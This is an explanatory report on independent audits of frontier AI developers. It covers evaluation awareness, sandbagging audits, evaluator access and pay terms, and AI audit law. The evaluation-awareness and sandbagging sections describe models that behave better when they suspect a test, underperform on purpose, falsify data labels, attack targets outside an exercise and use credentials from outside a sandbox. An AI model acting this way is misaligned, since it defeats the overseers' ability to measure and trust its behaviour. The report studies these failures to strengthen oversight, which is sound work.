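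Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes a further term that lets Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. This term helps guard against silent suppression, and requiring confirmation can keep rumours out of a report. Neither helps when an employee is too worried to tell Apollo something.

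OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. But no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale. Those messages would give an auditor another way to learn what staff had said to one another before they knew an outsider would ask. They would also contain much private and commercially sensitive material, and staff might move difficult conversations elsewhere once they knew auditors were reading.

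In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the dismissed employees' request that OpenAI set out more clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The Wall Street Journal describes a simpler starting rule in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, under which employees should share information with METR unless it falls under a listed exception, such as model architecture. Employees can follow that rule without first asking a manager, although it still depends on the company not punishing honest mistakes.

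In June 2024, before these audits existed, current and former OpenAI staff raised the wider problem in an open letter, complaining that people who wanted to speak up about AI risks lacked whistleblower protection. They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Whistleblower protection would help someone who has decided to report wrongdoing, but auditors also need help from people who have made no such decision and are simply answering a question about why a test took three attempts.

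### What nobody has measured at AI companies

The same incentives could discourage a developer from looking for problems at all. If a bad test result would delay a release, a manager might choose an easier test or discuss the risk only by phone. Mu and colleagues could detect something similar in air monitoring because they knew when each monitor should have been running. An auditor of an AI developer needs a comparable list of the tests the company's policy required and when they were due, because the file would not otherwise show that a test was never run.

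Disappearing messages create another gap in the evidence. Korbak called them a basic security practice, and they do limit what a thief can steal from a phone. But they also destroy evidence that could have supported either side in the dispute over his dismissal. If managers used them to discuss safety decisions, an auditor would be missing evidence too.

There is no public evidence of how often AI developers avoid tests or records for these reasons, and nobody appears to have published a controlled study of their behaviour with and without auditors. The cases from air monitoring, hospitals and cars show that organisations can respond to observation, with effects ranging from under 2% to more than tenfold. We can't take a value of f for an AI company from these cases, because its staff, incentives and records are different.

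A developer with embedded evaluators could measure part of the effect of their presence. The company would keep the same automatic records all year and randomly choose the weeks in which evaluators attend safety meetings. Someone outside the teams involved would then compare missed checks and overrides in the weeks with and without evaluators. This would detect habits that staff can switch on and off, but not a fear of speaking that persists all year. Staff who knew about the comparison might also be careful every week, which would improve safety but hide the effect from the researchers.

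## Does an AI model behave differently when it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. A model can only judge this from the text it receives, which can contain clues such as an invented company name or a password left in an obvious place. The term doesn't imply consciousness.

An auditor has to separate three questions: whether the model can distinguish a test from real use, whether its chain of thought mentions this, and whether it then behaves differently. A model might recognise a maths benchmark and still solve the problems as it would for a customer. It might also behave better in a test without its chain of thought mentioning that it could be one.

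### Telling a test from real use

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models reached up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores in the newer study ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

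Asking a model whether a transcript comes from an evaluation needs only black-box access, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, and it labelled at most 5% of them as evaluations. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it labelled over 89% as evaluations. Both answers make sense, since a test can consist of a useful task. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which can understate a model's score by up to 0.08.

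Asking a model whether it is being tested also puts the idea of a test into its input. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while doing the original task. Nobody has established that models answer the question honestly.

An auditor who can read a model's activations can look there for signs that it recognizes a test, without having to ask it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a detector from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They applied it to six open models. In every model, the detector distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. For two of the models, they could also examine earlier checkpoints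 and found the distinction even before the developer had trained the models to follow instructions.

### What models write about being tested

System cards mostly report how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of its Astra samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate was 9.6% in OpenAI's own replays of employees' coding work. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Apollo's figure for the older GPT-5.5 is 27.7% in the Astra card, but Forkast reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in an earlier round of testing.

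The newest models mention being tested more often than the models they replaced. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

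A falling rate could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less, so Apollo's figure of only 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol is not necessarily good news. The difference can be large, as Anthropic found far more unspoken than spoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that internal signals of suspicion appeared in about 29% of transcripts in the main behavioural tests, and that another 9.4% of the model's turns were ambiguous.

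Heidari and colleagues tested whether the internal signal was linked to what the models wrote. They gave the six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model score each answer for signs that the model answering suspected a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal signal was hardly any stronger on prompts where a model did mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every case. Either the detector was picking up something other than suspicion, or the models seldom mentioned it when they recognised a test. In both cases, an auditor can't substitute one measure for the other.

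Outsiders often can't read all of a model's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports its counts of spoken awareness as a lower bound, partly because its researchers could see only part of the reasoning text for most of the models they studied. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's chains of thought.

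### Changing the suspicion itself

Researchers can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by changing the suspicion and keeping the task the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing o3's written reasoning. When they left in o3's own remarks about testing, covert actions were about 55% as common as when they removed those remarks. Adding such remarks to other runs cut the rate to 76% of its previous level. These ratios are estimates of f, the fraction of violations that still happen under observation. The true effect could be larger, because o3 may still have treated the task as a test after the remarks were removed.

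In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the models instead of the text. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one request named a plausible website or organisation and the other named an obviously fictitious one. An AI judge marked the passages where a model wrote that it might be facing a test, and the researchers trained probes that recognised these passages from the model's activations with 93–95% accuracy. They then adjusted the models' weights to weaken or strengthen the signal the probes detected.

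In a separate set of 150 paired tasks, such as forging a university transcript, they counted how often each model did what the prompt asked. These are the rates for tasks that named real institutions:

| Model | Unaltered | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 9% | 28% |

Qwen3 fits the usual worry, since it carried out twice as many harmful tasks when the signal was weakened. An ordinary test would therefore have understated the risk by half. The other two models did more harm when the signal was stronger. A model that takes the situation for an exercise may have less reason to refuse, and Abdelnabi and Salem found that remarks about being assessed often appeared with remarks about the scenario being unreal, sometimes in the same sentence. On their original requests, the judge's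 grades showed no significant change in how often the models complied, perhaps because the judge was bad at grading long, partly compliant answers.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in one set of tests, the model called out the evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal signals related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so evaluation awareness could explain only part of its improvement over them.

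An outside auditor needs white-box access to repeat the experiments on Qwen3 or Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the o3 experiment requires less access, but the auditor must still be able to edit a chain of thought and have the model continue from it, which ordinary customers of closed models usually can't do.

The results can mislead because an intervention may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, strong interventions made some models return empty or garbled answers, and a model that has become less capable overall may also misbehave more or less often. Researchers can check for this by making a random change of the same size and seeing whether it has the same effect. They can also test the intervention on a model whose correct response is known in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes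 a model that researchers trained to add certain notes to its computer code only during evaluations. When they shifted its activations towards real use, it added fewer notes. This shows that the technique can work, though on a habit that researchers had trained in deliberately.

### Making tests look like real use

If a model reacts to signs of a test, an auditor can try to remove them. The auditor needs only black-box access, plus the model's chains of thought to see which signs it noticed. Knowing which tools and standing instructions the model has in the real product also helps.

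Adding plausible names and websites to a test does not reliably prevent a model from suspecting that it is being tested. In Abdelnabi and Salem's data, between 36% and 47% of the passages that voiced suspicion came from the realistic version of the request. Dangerous situations are also unusual, which may itself raise suspicion. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model often mentioned being tested and that all the tests were variants of three basic stories, so the model had probably also recognised the tests it did not remark on. If an auditor rewrites such a story until the model stops mentioning a test, the model may still recognise it as one.

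Testers can avoid inventing a scenario by replaying real work, as OpenAI's researchers did with ChatGPT conversations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models, with another AI system simulating the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions side by side. It mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

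Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The 0.76% figure comes from a mixture of older models, so it doesn't show how often Astra would mention being evaluated in real use. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged replays. Openly stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain why Astra did better, although this check can't rule out an effect of suspicion that neither model wrote down.

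The older model's writing may reveal that a conversation is a replay. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked. All six judge models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Having the model under test rewrite as many as nine of the final messages didn't remove the difference. A replay can also only begin from situations that an older model got into, so it provides little evidence about the situations a new model would create over a long job of its own.

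Replays require the developer's private conversations and, for coding work, copies of the files as they were at the time. An outsider would have to run the replays inside the company or accept the company's results. Public collections of chats don't include the private workspaces that an agent uses.

### Comparing tests with what happens after release

The second measure that exposed Volkswagen's cars was a drive on real roads. The equivalent for a model is to compare its behaviour in tests with a record of what it does for customers. Only the developer has that record, so the auditor needs access to it, or at least to counts of what the monitoring system flagged and evidence of how much that system misses. Requests that the auditor sends from ordinary accounts are less useful here, because the model may recognise them as tests even if the company doesn't.

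The two rates can also differ for other reasons. People give a more capable model harder work and wider permissions, and the public product has safeguards that testers often switch off. OpenAI gives this as a reason for preferring replays, in which two models face the same tasks. The comparison also comes too late to inform the release decision. Its great advantage is that it captures the effects of suspicion that no probe or judge detected, as long as the resulting misbehaviour is visible in the record.

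Sometimes a *bad* result is hard to interpret without evidence from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified its flaws. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI noted that in past incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of an environment simulated and then gone out of bounds. AISI was still studying how much this reasoning affects Astra's actions.

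### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose. This is called sandbagging, and it is hard to detect from the answers because a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch it. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

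Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors could detect deliberate underperformance. A red team at the UK institute trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tests.

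In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be underperforming. Probes gave a correct warning on one model across many tests, but the red team's odd habits also set them off. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models, and its score rose to two out of five, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

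Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat a jump in the score as proof of sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests didn't work, nor did training the models not to refuse.

This result is useful to an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do, because the auditor can train the model on a few correct examples and report the higher score without deciding whether the earlier failures were deliberate. The method requires fine-tuning access, and correct examples may be impossible to supply for the hardest tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to restore than one a model hides for reasons of its own. On the other hand, their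 red team directly trained the models to hide abilities, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, and a model that did might be easier to catch.

The evidence for suspicions about actual products is much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements and another found mixed results. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but evaluators also use different tasks and prompts, and scores often change slightly between versions. Comparing the model's scores before and after training it on a few examples would be more informative than comparing evaluators' results.

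### How much is a good result worth?

Apollo had access to Astra for three days, and to its chains of thought for two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to give any assessment of the model's alignment because it mentioned testing so often.

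Apollo reported that in a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra said it suspected a test in half of its runs, and all 17 cases came from the other half, the rate in that other half would be 0.34%, about a hundredth of Sol's. Spoken suspicion could hide a much higher rate only if it arose mainly in runs where Astra would otherwise have falsified labels. Silent suspicion is harder to dismiss because it could have been present in all 10,000 runs.

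Others think that recognising a test is mostly harmless. Benchmark questions don't look much like ordinary requests, and Heidari and colleagues found the distinction even in models that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that it begins as pattern recognition. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% when they appeared to be under observation, and another which found that spoken awareness had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real usage, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

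Anthropic suggested that recognising a test might simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles, without any intent to deceive. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but the test would still overstate how well the model behaves in real use if the reminder is missing there. Anthropic itself called the influence "problematic" even if the mechanism is benign.

Where researchers have measured the effect of testing on a model's behaviour, it has been moderate. If a model misbehaves 55% as often in tests as in real use, as one of the o3 experiments suggests, 3,000 clean runs put an upper limit of about 0.18% on the misbehaviour rate in real use, instead of 0.1%. An auditor could still conclude that the model rarely misbehaves, but not that its rate is just below some limit. However, o3 and the open models are well behind current models, and nobody outside the companies has been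 able to run the same experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Comparisons between models can be more robust than absolute rates if the models are about equally likely to suspect they are being tested. When Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that fall could be an observer effect, since Mythos 5.2 is among the most suspicious Claude models. But Help Net Security reports almost the same rate, 3.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which voices suspicion less often, so a low rate evidently doesn't require as much suspicion as Mythos 5.2 shows.

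Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable it is as a test. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about being graded much like one whose questions leaked into the training data. Both suggestions are sensible, and an auditor can apply them to bad results as well as good ones, because readers also need to know if a model misbehaved while writing that the scenario was fake.

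## Who controls an auditor's access, pay and right to publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI called for "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The talks concerned embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The companies feared that the evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

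Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. But Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic had apparently changed its position in some of the talks by 8 October, and it announced its terms a week later.

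### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators at the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR was the only evaluator at that tier in mid-October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

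Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents or practices. It can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say that a cut went too far as long as it doesn't reveal what the cut contained. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can check the team's reasoning.

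A developer that cannot veto a report can still remove a great deal from it. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. That right covers much more than the narrow categories Anthropic described in October. METR's 11 weeks of access had begun before that announcement, so older terms may explain the difference.

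SecureBio has a smaller role. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic will consider giving it broader rights afterwards. Anthropic's announcement originally placed SecureBio in the lowest tier, but the company deleted that statement, according to Soni's corrected Reuters story, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*.

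Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The tasks include trying to break the models' safeguards and assessing their alignment, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Anthropic said at the time that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's". In October it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

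Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. Testing whether a new evaluator can keep secrets is reasonable. But the evaluator can publish freely only after writing reports that need Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic decides when this trial period ends.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors. Two of them published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other terms below come from OpenAI's announcement and press reports.

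| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Agreed claims about selected models, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | One report, with redactions and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
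| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, which starts in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This rule takes little effort to follow and is useful because a developer that refuses a reasonable request has to expect readers to hear about it. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit, since those models may be the company's most capable.

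The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access, which lets it appeal above the managers it deals with, although the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research had when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can both say when redactions affected their conclusions.

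The agreements are narrow in other respects. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged that this covers less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central task of an audit.

The scope may also shrink after the work begins. In November Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also planned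 to assess claims about testing and internal use, and one part of a single training run provides little evidence about either.

### Selection, pay and the power to end access

An auditor can depend on a developer because the developer selected it, pays it or can end its access. Each of these gives even an honest auditor a reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on its premises, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could also cite them to keep out a persistent investigator, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was the real reason.

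METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. The free usage it accepted for the investigation at OpenAI was worth roughly $400,000, less than 1% of that sum, so METR could afford to do without it. METR's critics are more concerned about social ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have links to the AI safety movement. Refusing money doesn't answer that objection. Shared worries about AI probably wouldn't make METR complacent about risk in general, but they could make it quicker to trust Anthropic's staff than another company's.

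By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, although Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

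Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may technically meet them. But the people at Accenture who sell Claude to other businesses would still have a stake in what their colleagues at Faculty publish.

METR's funding doesn't protect it from losing access. Anthropic invited METR's team voluntarily, and an evaluator that specialises in examining AI companies from the inside cannot do much of its work from outside. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that wanting developers to stay willing to invite outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls. A developer can also make access less useful without ending it, for example by making its staff afraid to talk, as former employees say happened after OpenAI's dismissals.

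### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Each kind of dependence has done serious damage in other industries. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. A dispute over the accounts would have put the larger fee at risk. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture would have to choose between being Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner.

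Rating fees alone were enough to compromise credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If one agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Each agency could see that strict ratings lost business, so nobody had to threaten it. A developer that can choose among several evaluators can also go to a more compliant one, and the public may never learn which ones it passed over.

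The American aviation regulator, the FAA, authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Some of these employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

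These employees had better access than any visiting inspector, but what they knew did not reach the regulator. An embedded evaluator works in much the same place but for a different employer, which removes the most direct kind of pressure. The contract can still prevent the evaluator from sharing findings outside the company, so the right to publish matters as much as access.

### The Gujarat experiment

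Case histories can show how a check failed, but not how much better a more independent auditor would have done. The best causal evidence on that comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and a random draw put about half of them under new rules:

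- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish a result.
- A separate team made back-checks, returning to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful at the plants covered by the new ones, so the difference came largely from the rules rather than the auditors' character.

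The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

This experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can ruin an audit and that changing it can help. But the researchers introduced the new rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. If the back-checks caused most of the improvement, for example, a central fund without them would achieve little.

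AI audits also differ from measurements at a chimney. A second team could repeat a hacking test or trace a sample of log entries and compare its results with the auditor's. A judgement that the risk of sabotage is "very low" would be much harder to back-check, because two competent teams could honestly disagree. Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors, and a group that specialises in biology can't easily take over a test of monitoring software, though a fund could still draw lots among the qualified groups in each specialty. Finally, the plants in Gujarat faced a regulator that could punish them, while a developer with a bad audit mostly faces embarrassment unless the law imposes consequences.

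### What the law requires

As of December 2026, outside audits of frontier developers in the United States are still mostly voluntary.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, for companies that signed it | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
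| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | An independent organisation must judge the developer's safety protocols |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | A voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

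The European code, published in July 2025, has the most detailed terms on access. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may show this in other ways. Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model that carries systemic risk before its release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. After release, they must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with minimal safeguards. These terms address refusal of access fairly well, but the developer still selects the evaluators.

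The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These documents are useful to auditors, but neither state requires companies to give auditors access.

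Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The first audits are due in 2028, so auditors and developers have about a year to agree on what an adequate audit involves. If they don't, companies may buy the least demanding review that satisfies the law.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored in Congress by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require an independent organisation to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports that requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Such a law would stop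 a developer from ending audits altogether, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one unless the law also governed how auditors are selected.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories of the White House accord as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The accord's wording is loose enough for even narrow reviews to count.

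### The market for licensed auditors

Some reformers want governments to create a market of competing private auditors. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom has promoted one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023. The government would set the outcomes that developers must achieve and license private organisations to check whether they do. Participation would be voluntary, and developers certified by one of these organisations would get partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to enforce the government's standards could lose its licence.

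The case for this is partly that AI changes faster than agencies usually write rules, and that private firms can pay enough to hire people with the right skills. Auditors who compete for business also have a reason to develop better tests. Freedman hopes, too, that separating technical findings from political decisions will protect the findings from political pressure.

Scholl thinks the market would reward lenient auditors, because the developer chooses among the licensed auditors and wants a certificate that is quick and cheap. In many industries buyers push for strictness because they don't want to be harmed by what they buy. Somebody who buys a building, for example, doesn't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it, so customers may even prefer a model whose maker spent less effort on compliance.

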